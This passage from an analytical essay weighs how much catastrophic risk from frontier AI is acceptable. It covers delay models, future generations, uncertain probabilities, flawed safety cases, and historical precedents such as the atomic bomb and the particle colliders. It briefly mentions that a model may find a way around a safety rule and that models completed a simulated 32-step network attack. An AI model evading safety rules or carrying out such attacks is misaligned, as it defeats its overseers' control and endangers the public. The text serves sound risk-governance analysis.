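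The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%, partly because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses relatively little. Private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record.

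Their planner is risk-neutral, so the slow start comes only from irreversibility and learning. But the result is for a disaster that reduces output without killing everyone, and it requires a regulator who can control use sector by sector. Once a model's weights are published, a ban on using it in laboratories would restrict only people who chose to comply.

Which assumption fits frontier AI probably depends on the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models, so companies can discover some dangerous abilities before release. It is much harder to learn in a laboratory how millions of people will misuse a model or come to depend on it. A limited, reversible release provides some of this information and keeps the choice open.

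### The generations that would never live

A count of 8 billion deaths leaves out everyone who would have been born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that this makes the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord extended this concern to any event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

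Häggström shows how much counting future people can change the expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive today means 8,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once estimated, on assumptions meant to be conservative, that $10^{16}$ people could still live on Earth. If they count too, the same chance means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. The year's delay in the example would then be worthwhile if it removed just 1 in 10 billion of the risk.

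Many people give little or no weight to those who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, something is bad only if it is bad for someone, and a person who is never conceived loses nothing. Someone who holds this view has to give possible people almost no weight, because even if each counted for a millionth as much as a living person, $10^{16}$ of them would outweigh everyone alive today.

That is hard to reconcile with some ordinary judgements. Most people think it would be wrong to bury nuclear waste where it will poison people in 300 years, although those people don't exist yet and different policies might lead to different people being born. A defender can reply that the waste will harm people who will live, while extinction prevents anyone from living. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the end of humanity would be no loss beyond the harm to the last generation.

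The size of the estimate is easier to dispute. If other dangers give humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, it can expect to last about another 1,000 years. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, that means 130 billion more people rather than $10^{16}$. An AI catastrophe would still mean the loss of about 17 times as many lives as there are people alive today, but the year's delay would have to remove about 1 in 140,000 of the risk instead of 1 in 10 billion.

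Häggström notes that some estimates of the number of future people, which include people in other galaxies, are so large that even a $10^{-30}$ chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths. Taken literally, these estimates would make it hard to justify crossing a street, because doing so could start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. Häggström has some sympathy for the argument from future generations but now considers it an impractical detour, because an AI that killed everyone alive would be bad enough without counting future generations.

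### The people who die while others wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest recent case against long delays. It compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. By design, it counts only people who are alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day.

The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they can expect about 1,400 years. With a probability $x$ that it kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy if

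$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, and if it added one year, 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the alternative is never having superintelligence, but most supporters of stricter limits want companies to wait until it is safer.

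Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when a year of life counts the same whenever it comes:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
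| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits in the table are for high risks that fall slowly. If the risk falls quickly, there is soon little left to gain from waiting, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

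The table doesn't show how much risk is left at the launch. From Bostrom's equations, if waiting is worthwhile at all, it should continue until the risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r},$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40), $m_1$ is the chance with it (1 in 1,400), and $r$ is the rate of safety progress. If safety research removes 10% of the risk each year, $p^*$ is about 19%, or 1.5 billion expected deaths. If it removes 90%, $p^*$ is about 1%. No existing risk limit comes near either figure.

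The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years to launch. If the risk stays at 50%, the best choice with the same discount is never to launch.

In a more detailed version, most safety progress comes just after companies have a system they could launch, because researchers can then study that system directly. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If tests are available, the best launch date depends on how the system performs. The developer should launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, which is an example of quasi-option value. Bostrom presents these results as considerations, not as a policy recommendation.

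### How much risk are the benefits worth?

AI would justify much less risk if it only made people richer than if it also helped them live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the largest one-time chance of extinction that a utilitarian planner should accept. He assumes that without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average, and that a year of life is worth six times a person's annual consumption. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

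| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and doubles life expectancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because people who already live well gain little from more wealth. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they add years of life, which is also what extinction would take away.

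In another version, the risk accumulates for as long as people use the AI. With 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ equal to 1, the planner uses it for 40 years and accepts a one in three chance that humanity ends. With γ equal to 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts with either value of γ. Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the result mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

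Giving later generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk in these calculations. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would benefit. But this result assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. If a delay of 20 years would make AI safer, nearly all of those future people could still have the longer lives.

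Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the calculation, and in 2025 corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases where pausing was best.

The table shows the risks a catastrophe-neutral planner would accept. Jones points out that the calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would want to be more cautious about extinction.

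### Other catastrophes and delays that never end

Advanced AI might also prevent other disasters, for example by detecting new pandemics early. Suppose other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, and the new model would remove them. A year's delay then means 8 million more expected deaths on top of the earlier example's million. To be worthwhile, the delay must have about a 1 in 900 chance of preventing AI from killing everyone, instead of 1 in 8,000.

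Counting later generations no longer favours delay so strongly, because the other dangers threaten them too. Even with $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, the delay must remove about 1 in 1,000 of the AI risk to be worthwhile. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, studied this kind of trade-off and was surprised by how easily taking a risk of a few percent could be rational. The argument depends on AI removing the other dangers, but AI could increase them instead. Bostrom thinks that systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them quickly.

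Martin and Pindyck give an example in which preventing one catastrophe makes preventing another not worth the cost. Two future disasters would each halve what people can consume, and preventing each one costs 35% of consumption. If there were only one disaster, people would give up at most 33% to prevent it, so it wouldn't be worth the cost. With two, they would give up 40% to prevent one, because a disaster does more harm to people whom another has already made poor. After paying for that, they would give up only 33% of what was left to prevent the other. The best policy is therefore to prevent exactly one. The example is about lost income, not lives, but a long delay to AI could have a similar effect if it left society with less money for preventing pandemics.

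A short pause could also become a lasting ban, Bostrom worries, especially under an international agreement that left no country free to continue. Politicians might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. A pause by a single leading company is less likely to last, because it ends when a competitor catches up.

We can include this danger in the example of the year's delay. With a 1% chance that the delay turns into a 40-year ban, the expected loss rises from 1 million lives to about 1.4 million, and the delay must remove about 1 in 5,800 of the AI risk. With a one in four chance, it must remove about 1 in 740. Still, a government can repeal a ban, even if it probably won't, while nobody can recall published weights or bring back an extinct species.

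Pauses can also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that development could move to secret military programmes or to countries that take less care. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance very suddenly when the pause ended. These are good objections to a badly designed pause, but they are weaker against a rule that lets a company offer a model on its own servers while making it wait to publish the weights, because people would already have most of the benefits.

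### Who may accept the risk?

People would gain and lose different amounts from a delay. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want superintelligence soon, and Jones finds that people who consume little should be more willing to gamble. An average over the whole population hides these conflicts and doesn't show who is entitled to decide.

Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump the car over an opening drawbridge. This would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing you and the two relatives travelling with you. You would refuse. Unlike the driver, AI companies have not asked the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström accepts that the benefits of AI are much greater than five minutes saved, so the example is mainly about consent and doesn't show that the risk is too high.

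Requiring everyone's consent would let any one person stop a project that could help billions. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper, Häggström instead asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for assuming that people mainly want as many good years of life as possible. Häggström thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's calculations don't show that people would accept the trade either.

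The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and Häggström warns against applying it separately to each new model. If every release had its own independent 2% chance of ending humanity, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each of the 35 releases could have only about a 1 in 1,700 chance.

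## What if nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Nobody can check a limit on human extinction the way a carmaker can check a limit on road deaths, by letting its cars drive and counting the deaths. The calculations about delay all assumed a probability of catastrophe, so a regulator who doesn't know that probability needs another way to decide how strict to be.

### What a clean record can prove

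If a fleet causes deaths independently at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it drives for $T$ hours without killing anyone is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

At the EU's figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, this chance falls to 5% after about 30 million hours. A fleet with a death rate at or above that figure would drive that long without a death at most 5% of the time, so such a record supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the fleet meets the figure. If one person dies, the fleet needs about 47 million hours for the same confidence.

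The imagined fleet of a million vehicles would drive 30 million hours in less than four days, while 1,500 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need five and a half years. That is too long to wait before the first sale, so guidance from the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, lets manufacturers use simulations or test parts of a system separately. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if its camera and its radar both miss the person, and each sensor does so once in 10,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss together once in 100 million encounters. Showing this directly would take about 300 million encounters without a double miss, but testing each sensor separately takes only about 30,000. The separate tests are enough only if the misses are independent. If one miss in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as heavy snow, they miss together about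 once in a million encounters, 100 times more often.

Even the vehicle limit can't be tested without some assumptions. A software update could change the death rate, and ordinary driving provides little evidence about a fault that affects the whole fleet once in a decade. But engineers can keep comparing their predictions with real crashes and will soon notice a large error.

Frontier models have no comparable record. If we count the four years since ChatGPT's release as free of AI catastrophes, the same formula supports only the claim that such catastrophes happen less than about 0.75 times a year. It would take 60,000 years to confirm the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, about 1 in 20,000 a year. It would take about 80 million years to confirm the catastrophe-neutral limit of once in 27 million years, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

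Humanity's survival is also weaker evidence of safety than a clean driving record. Anyone who looks back at human history will find that humanity has survived, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found this problem in an argument that treated the Earth's survival as evidence that particle collider experiments were safe.

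If a theory of large disasters also predicts how often small ones happen, researchers can test the theory against the small accidents they observe. This should work fairly well for cyberattacks, because there are many of them. It works less well for losing control of an AI system, a risk for which Ziosi and colleagues found no relevant historical data.

### Rules for deciding without a probability

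Stefánsson sorts risks by how much people know about their probability. Astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact with good confidence. For a climate catastrophe, people may know only a range or a minimum, such as "at least 10%". Stefánsson considers the probability of extinction from AI even less well known, because experts are willing to name a figure but would readily admit that it is a guess.

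Keeney's definition of a more catastrophic risk can't be applied when the probability of catastrophe is unknown, because it compares risks with equal expected deaths. Suppose a model's yearly chance of killing everyone is between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000. Its expected deaths are then between 8 and 8 million a year, so we can't tell whether they are above or below the automated fleet's 300. Even a regulator strongly averse to catastrophe might not know which technology to restrict more.

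*Maxmin expected utility*, a rule from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, applies when people know only a range for the probability. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility at every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest result is best. Suppose that releasing a model now would save a million more lives than releasing it in a year, but would carry a chance of between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 of killing 8 billion people, and that waiting would make it perfectly safe. Compared with waiting, releasing it now saves an expected 992,000 lives at the lowest probability and loses an expected 7 million at the highest, so a decision-maker following the rule would wait.

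This gives the most worried adviser a great deal of power. If a new adviser thinks the risk is 1 in 10, the company must use that figure, however many other advisers give lower ones. Stefánsson considers the rule arguably too cautious and mentions a softer version, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst results. In the example, the company should release the model now only if the worst result gets less than about 12% of the weight. But the softer version includes no method for choosing the weight, and the decision here depends on it.

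Precautionary principles are less exact, and they don't specify how much care is enough. Stefánsson reports that people disagree about how to interpret them, but generally agree that they call for special care when the science is uncertain and an action could cause a catastrophe. This advice is reasonable if only one option is dangerous. But if delaying AI could also leave humanity exposed to a pandemic that AI would have stopped, the principle seems to forbid both the release and the delay.

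Someone could instead postpone the decision until better evidence arrives. Stefánsson notes that this may not be a separate option, because postponing may amount to choosing the status quo. Still, a pause worked well in biology. In 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the results might include new pathogens. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, biologists kept to the moratorium even though they disagreed about the danger. A 1975 conference let most of the work resume under strict guidelines but recommended forbidding the most dangerous experiments. Scientists relaxed many of the guidelines as the work proved mostly safe. Berg later said they had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful, since they had no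 data. Frontier AI companies would probably find it harder to pause, because they have much more money at stake and are competing with one another.

The opposite approach is to ignore risks below some very small probability, because a regulator who investigated every conceivable disaster would never finish. One problem with this rule is that many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. Another is that a regulator who doesn't know the probability of an AI catastrophe can't know whether it is small enough to ignore.

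### Could tiny probabilities take over every decision?

Without such a cutoff, the largest imaginable harm might dominate every choice. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to hurt an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but however low you set the probability, the stranger can name enough victims to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

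One reply is that the harm has a limit. Stefánsson cites the philosopher John Broome, who points out that humanity is a finite species on a finite planet. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death, which is too little to justify reorganising society. The reply is weaker for someone who also counts $10^{16}$ future people, because the same chance then amounts to 10,000 expected lives lost.

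Ord and colleagues reply that many far-fetched dangers cancel out. Dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. This argument is convincing for the pencil, but it doesn't help with frontier models, because people have described how a model might help someone make a pathogen, and nobody has described a similar way for an unreleased model to cause one.

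*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the survey estimates, most of which are fractions of a percent or higher. But those estimates cover all AI over decades, so the argument supports taking AI risk as a whole seriously more than it supports any particular limit on a single release.

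*Big Bang, Low Bar* also denies that the lack of statistics makes AI a special case. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to rely on either, so they had to use their judgement. When a decision is unavoidable, people have only rough estimates to go on, and they must compare doing nothing with the other options. This is a good reason to use experts' guesses, but not to write them into law as if they were measurements.

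### When the safety argument may be wrong

Suppose a company does produce a very low number. Its report concludes that a model has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe this year. Ord and colleagues point out that the report really gives the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

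$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that a catastrophe is unlikely even if it is flawed, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

The risk is one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report claims, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. Claiming a much lower probability would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in a talk at Oxford, but if that estimate has the same chance of being mistaken, the risk is still one in a million.

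A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a fairly low estimate. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked papers as closely as the best journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw can be in the background theory, in the model built from it, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A spacecraft bound for Mars was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

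If a report's estimate of the risk is one in a billion, the possibility of a mistake should raise our own estimate, because the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, so someone who is 99.9% sure that AI will kill everyone should become less certain. For an estimate of 10%, the correction barely matters.

The calculation's weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest term to estimate. Their figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Someone who thinks the feared event is physically impossible could choose a far smaller number, but they would need an argument for it, and that argument might also be wrong.

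Additional arguments help if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 2 in a billion. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the total risk is about 1 in 10 million.

The table applies this to the earlier limits on an event that kills everyone, assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of the event each year if every safety argument fails. It leaves out any risk that remains when the arguments are sound.

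| Source of the limit | Highest yearly probability | Largest acceptable chance that the safety case is flawed | Independent arguments needed if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aversion exponent 0.84 | 1.4 in a million | 1 in 700 | 1 |
| Exponent 1 | 3.7 in 100 million | 1 in 27,000 | 2 |
| Exponent 1.2 | 4 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.6 million | 3 |
| British line, slope −1 | 1.2 in a trillion | 1 in 820 million | 3 |
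| Exponent 2 | $4.5 \times 10^{-18}$ | 1 in 220 trillion | 5 |

One good argument can't support even the catastrophe-neutral limit. The stricter limits need three to five arguments that share no assumptions, which are hard to produce when researchers can't yet explain most of what happens inside a model. In practice, choosing an exponent of 1.2 or 2 would therefore make no difference, because a company that couldn't meet the looser limit couldn't meet the stricter one either, and no company's claim to meet the stricter one would be believable.

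The same reasoning is awkward for people who are sure that AI is safe. Suppose a sceptic puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in a billion but admits a 1% chance that the reasoning behind this is wrong, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, or 82,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 300 for the fleet. The sceptic can dispute the 1 in 1,000, since nobody has measured it.

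### The bomb and the colliders

Physicists have twice had to decide what chance of destroying the world was acceptable. During the Second World War, some of the scientists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton had apparently decided to stop if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and the calculated risk was slightly lower.

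Writers on AI often cite this as a precedent, but the number is doubtful. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found that the scientists' analysis gave strong physical reasons why the atmosphere would not ignite, but no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent still thinks Compton probably stated the figure, because he never corrected Buck's article.

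The limit is therefore evidence of what one scientist would accept in a war against Nazi Germany, but it doesn't provide a method for setting limits. AI Impacts calculates that it meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive. The limit is also far below current estimates of the risk from AI. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a post from MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, notes that a 5% chance of extinction is about 10,000 times the limit. The post acknowledges that this compares the risk of a whole field with that of a single project, and leaves out the benefits of AI.

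The second case is better documented. In 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, people worried that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Two groups of physicists gave theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea. They also calculated upper bounds on the risk, using the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars. One group's main bound was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years of operation, which the group called safe and stringent.

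Kent multiplied that bound by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. The other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths. In its first draft, that group had described an even weaker bound as comfortable, but it withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism. As Kent stresses, these figures are upper bounds, not estimates. The true risk may well have been zero, but a bound that allows 120 expected deaths can't be reassuring on its own.

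Kent derived a stricter limit from British rules for nuclear waste, which capped the yearly risk of an event that might kill about five people at one in a million. For the same number of expected deaths, the limit on the risk of killing everyone is about $10^{-15}$ a year. Counting $10^{17}$ future lives lowers it to $10^{-22}$. These limits have the same problem as the British line for chemical sites, because they apply a rule for one small local danger to the whole world. They allow five expected deaths in a million years, while the automated fleet causes 300 every year. No safety argument could show that a risk is this low if such arguments have anything like a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

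Some people in the collider debate preferred an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is lower than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent doesn't see why a natural risk should make a new one acceptable. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

Kent's most useful recommendations are about procedure. People should agree on an acceptable risk well before an experiment, and experts with no stake in it should take part in the debate. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had also suggested appointing a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the safety case. The collider's history supports this, since the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed and repaired the gap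 in its safety argument. A later report on the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva used three arguments in sequence, so that if one failed, the next still gave some protection. Ord and colleagues praised this but thought the report should not be the final word.

### Proposals that rely less on a single number

For frontier AI, people have recently proposed detailed models of how harm could happen, fixed safeguards that don't depend on a probability estimate, and a heavier burden of proof on companies.

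Touzet and colleagues want companies to map each path from a dangerous capability to harm and estimate the probability of every step. Where there are no data, experts can be asked for estimates in a structured way. In one study, researchers showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could do, and asked how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step. Independent auditors would check the company's work, and a regulator would compare the result with a limit set in advance.

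A risk model can be useful even if its numbers are very uncertain. When Anterola and colleagues modelled cyberattacks, they started from an estimate that cybercrime does between $100 billion and $1 trillion of damage a year. Anywhere in that range, offering the most capable AI models of June 2026 to the public added more than their benchmark of $1 billion in expected damage a year. Whether access limited to vetted customers also exceeded the benchmark depended on the inputs. The benchmark is imperfect because California's law applies the $1 billion figure to a single incident, while most of the modelled damage comes from many small frauds. The risk model also leaves out AI's help to defenders.

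Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards if a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network even once within a fixed computing budget. They didn't base this proposed limit on the dollar figures. Two models released in April 2026 have completed the attack within that budget, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An outsider can check whether a model has crossed a limit like this without knowing the probability of a disaster, although the simulation is only a stand-in for real attacks.

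Fixed safeguards go further by requiring a system to survive certain events however unlikely they are. Touzet and colleagues found them in all five industries they examined, usually alongside probabilities. A nuclear plant has to withstand the sudden loss of its coolant even if a safety system fails at the same time. An airliner has to be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme accepts measurements and tests as evidence for certification, such as proof that a hull withstands a given pressure, but doesn't accept probabilities, because nobody can verify them.

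Touzet and colleagues argue that companies should have to prove that the most severe AI risks have zero probability. No proof can guarantee this, since a proof can rest on a false assumption. Their comparison with other industries supports a weaker rule, under which a system must survive a list of specified failures. Even this rule is difficult to apply to frontier models, because nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail, a model may find a way around a safety rule, and a company can't test a real loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. In the meantime, a regulator could apply fixed rules to the equipment around a model, for example by requiring that no single employee or stolen password is enough to copy its weights.

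### A heavier burden of proof

A regulator can also make a limit stricter, without changing the number, by requiring more confidence that it is met. A fleet needs about 7 million hours without a death to show with 50% confidence that it meets the EU's figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, and about ten times as many, 69 million, to show it with 99.9% confidence.

Who has to provide the evidence matters even more. A new vehicle has no driving record, so if a regulator had to prove it dangerous, the company could sell it immediately. The EU regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which remains responsible for safety even after approval. When nobody knows the probability of a harm, the side with the burden of proof usually loses, so a rule that puts it on the company is strict even without a numerical threshold.

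Frontier companies have begun to accept part of this burden voluntarily. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 policy on chemical and biological weapons, which calls for "a compelling argument" that a model does not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. In 2025, OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need them. These are real precautions, but the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the argument is compelling.

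*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed five companies' policies from March 2025 or earlier and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions. The paper argues that companies should publish estimates of the total risk, including dangers that nobody has yet thought of, so that others can criticise the estimates. An estimate of unknown dangers will be partly guesswork, but publishing it would still be useful because the company would have to defend it. A company that wrote "one in a billion", for example, would have to explain why its reasoning was so unlikely to be wrong. The EU's code of practice is less demanding. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires a safety margin in case tests miss some of a model's abilities, the model is improved after testing, or users get around its safeguards.

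If the burden of proof is heavy, nobody may be able to meet it. MIRI's engineer reports that mature industries don't start an operation if they can't assure its safety to the required level. If that level were a one in a trillion chance of extinction, the rule would ban frontier models, whatever their benefits. A regulator can avoid this by requiring different amounts of evidence at different stages. A small trial on the company's own servers might need one careful safety case and an outside reviewer. Publishing the weights might need several independent arguments, each examined by people whose job is to find flaws in it.

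## Does consistency require tighter frontier limits, or is the vehicle standard the anomaly?

Consistency means treating like cases alike and justifying any difference in treatment by a feature that matters. A town may set a lower speed limit outside a school than on a country road because children cross there, but it couldn't sensibly set a lower limit for red cars than for blue ones. A regulator who demands strong evidence from carmakers and much less from AI companies looks inconsistent, but isn't if the two differ in a way that justifies the gap.

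The factors that matter in setting a risk limit include how many people could die, how likely that is, what prevention would cost, whether those people agreed to the risk, and whether anyone could correct a mistake. Vehicles and frontier models differ on nearly all of these, so nobody should expect identical limits. The complaint is that their limits differ in the wrong direction.

### Three ways to remove the mismatch

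A government could relax the vehicle standard, tighten the frontier AI standard, or keep both and justify the difference. Consistency alone doesn't favour any of these. A parent who sends a ten-year-old to bed at eight and a six-year-old at nine has probably made a mistake, but moving either bedtime could fix it.

Some of the gap is easy to justify. Regulators can compare automated vehicles with human drivers, but they have no similar baseline for frontier models. That is a good reason to use a different kind of rule, such as a list of required safeguards instead of a death rate, but a poor reason to let companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Part of the gap exists because governments have regulated cars for about a century and frontier models for only a few years, but that doesn't justify it.

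A government could also change both rules at once. Suppose the latest requirement for automated vehicles costs $50 million per death prevented, while a safeguard that no AI company has yet adopted would cost $2 million per expected death prevented. Moving $100 million from the first to the second would prevent 50 expected deaths instead of two, so the government should loosen the vehicle rule and tighten the frontier rule. If the costs were reversed, it should do the opposite. Comparing costs therefore shows which rule to loosen and which to tighten, which an appeal to consistency does not.

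### Do people hold automated cars to a double standard?

The view that the vehicle standard is the anomaly relies heavily on surveys. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride-hailing car would have to be for them to ride in it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

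One explanation is that people overrate their own driving. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove the way they did. Someone who believes that would consider a car 10% safer than average more dangerous than driving themselves.

But overconfidence is probably not the main cause. In a later experiment with 1,925 people, Shariff and colleagues told half of them that most people overrate themselves. Those participants lowered their estimate of their own driving by about 12 percentile points and required less safety from human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars hardly changed. On average, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

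*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, measured how much safer self-driving cars must be than human drivers for people to accept them equally. Some participants in South Korea and China were asked which yearly death rates they could accept from human drivers, and others were asked the same about self-driving cars. To be equally acceptable, self-driving cars needed a death rate about 5.5 times lower in South Korea and 4.7 times lower in China, which the researchers summarise as four to five times as safe. In a follow-up with 292 Chinese students, in which self-driving and human-driven taxis were equally safe, lower trust in the self-driving taxi explained its lower acceptance better than fear did.

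The same study also gives a reason not to turn such answers into law. Half of the South Korean participants would accept a risk from human drivers of about 1 in 100,000 a year, but the actual risk was more than eight times higher. In China, the actual risk was about 90 times higher than the level half of the participants would accept. People who call these risks unacceptable still travel by road, and a regulator who took their answers literally would have to ban human driving.

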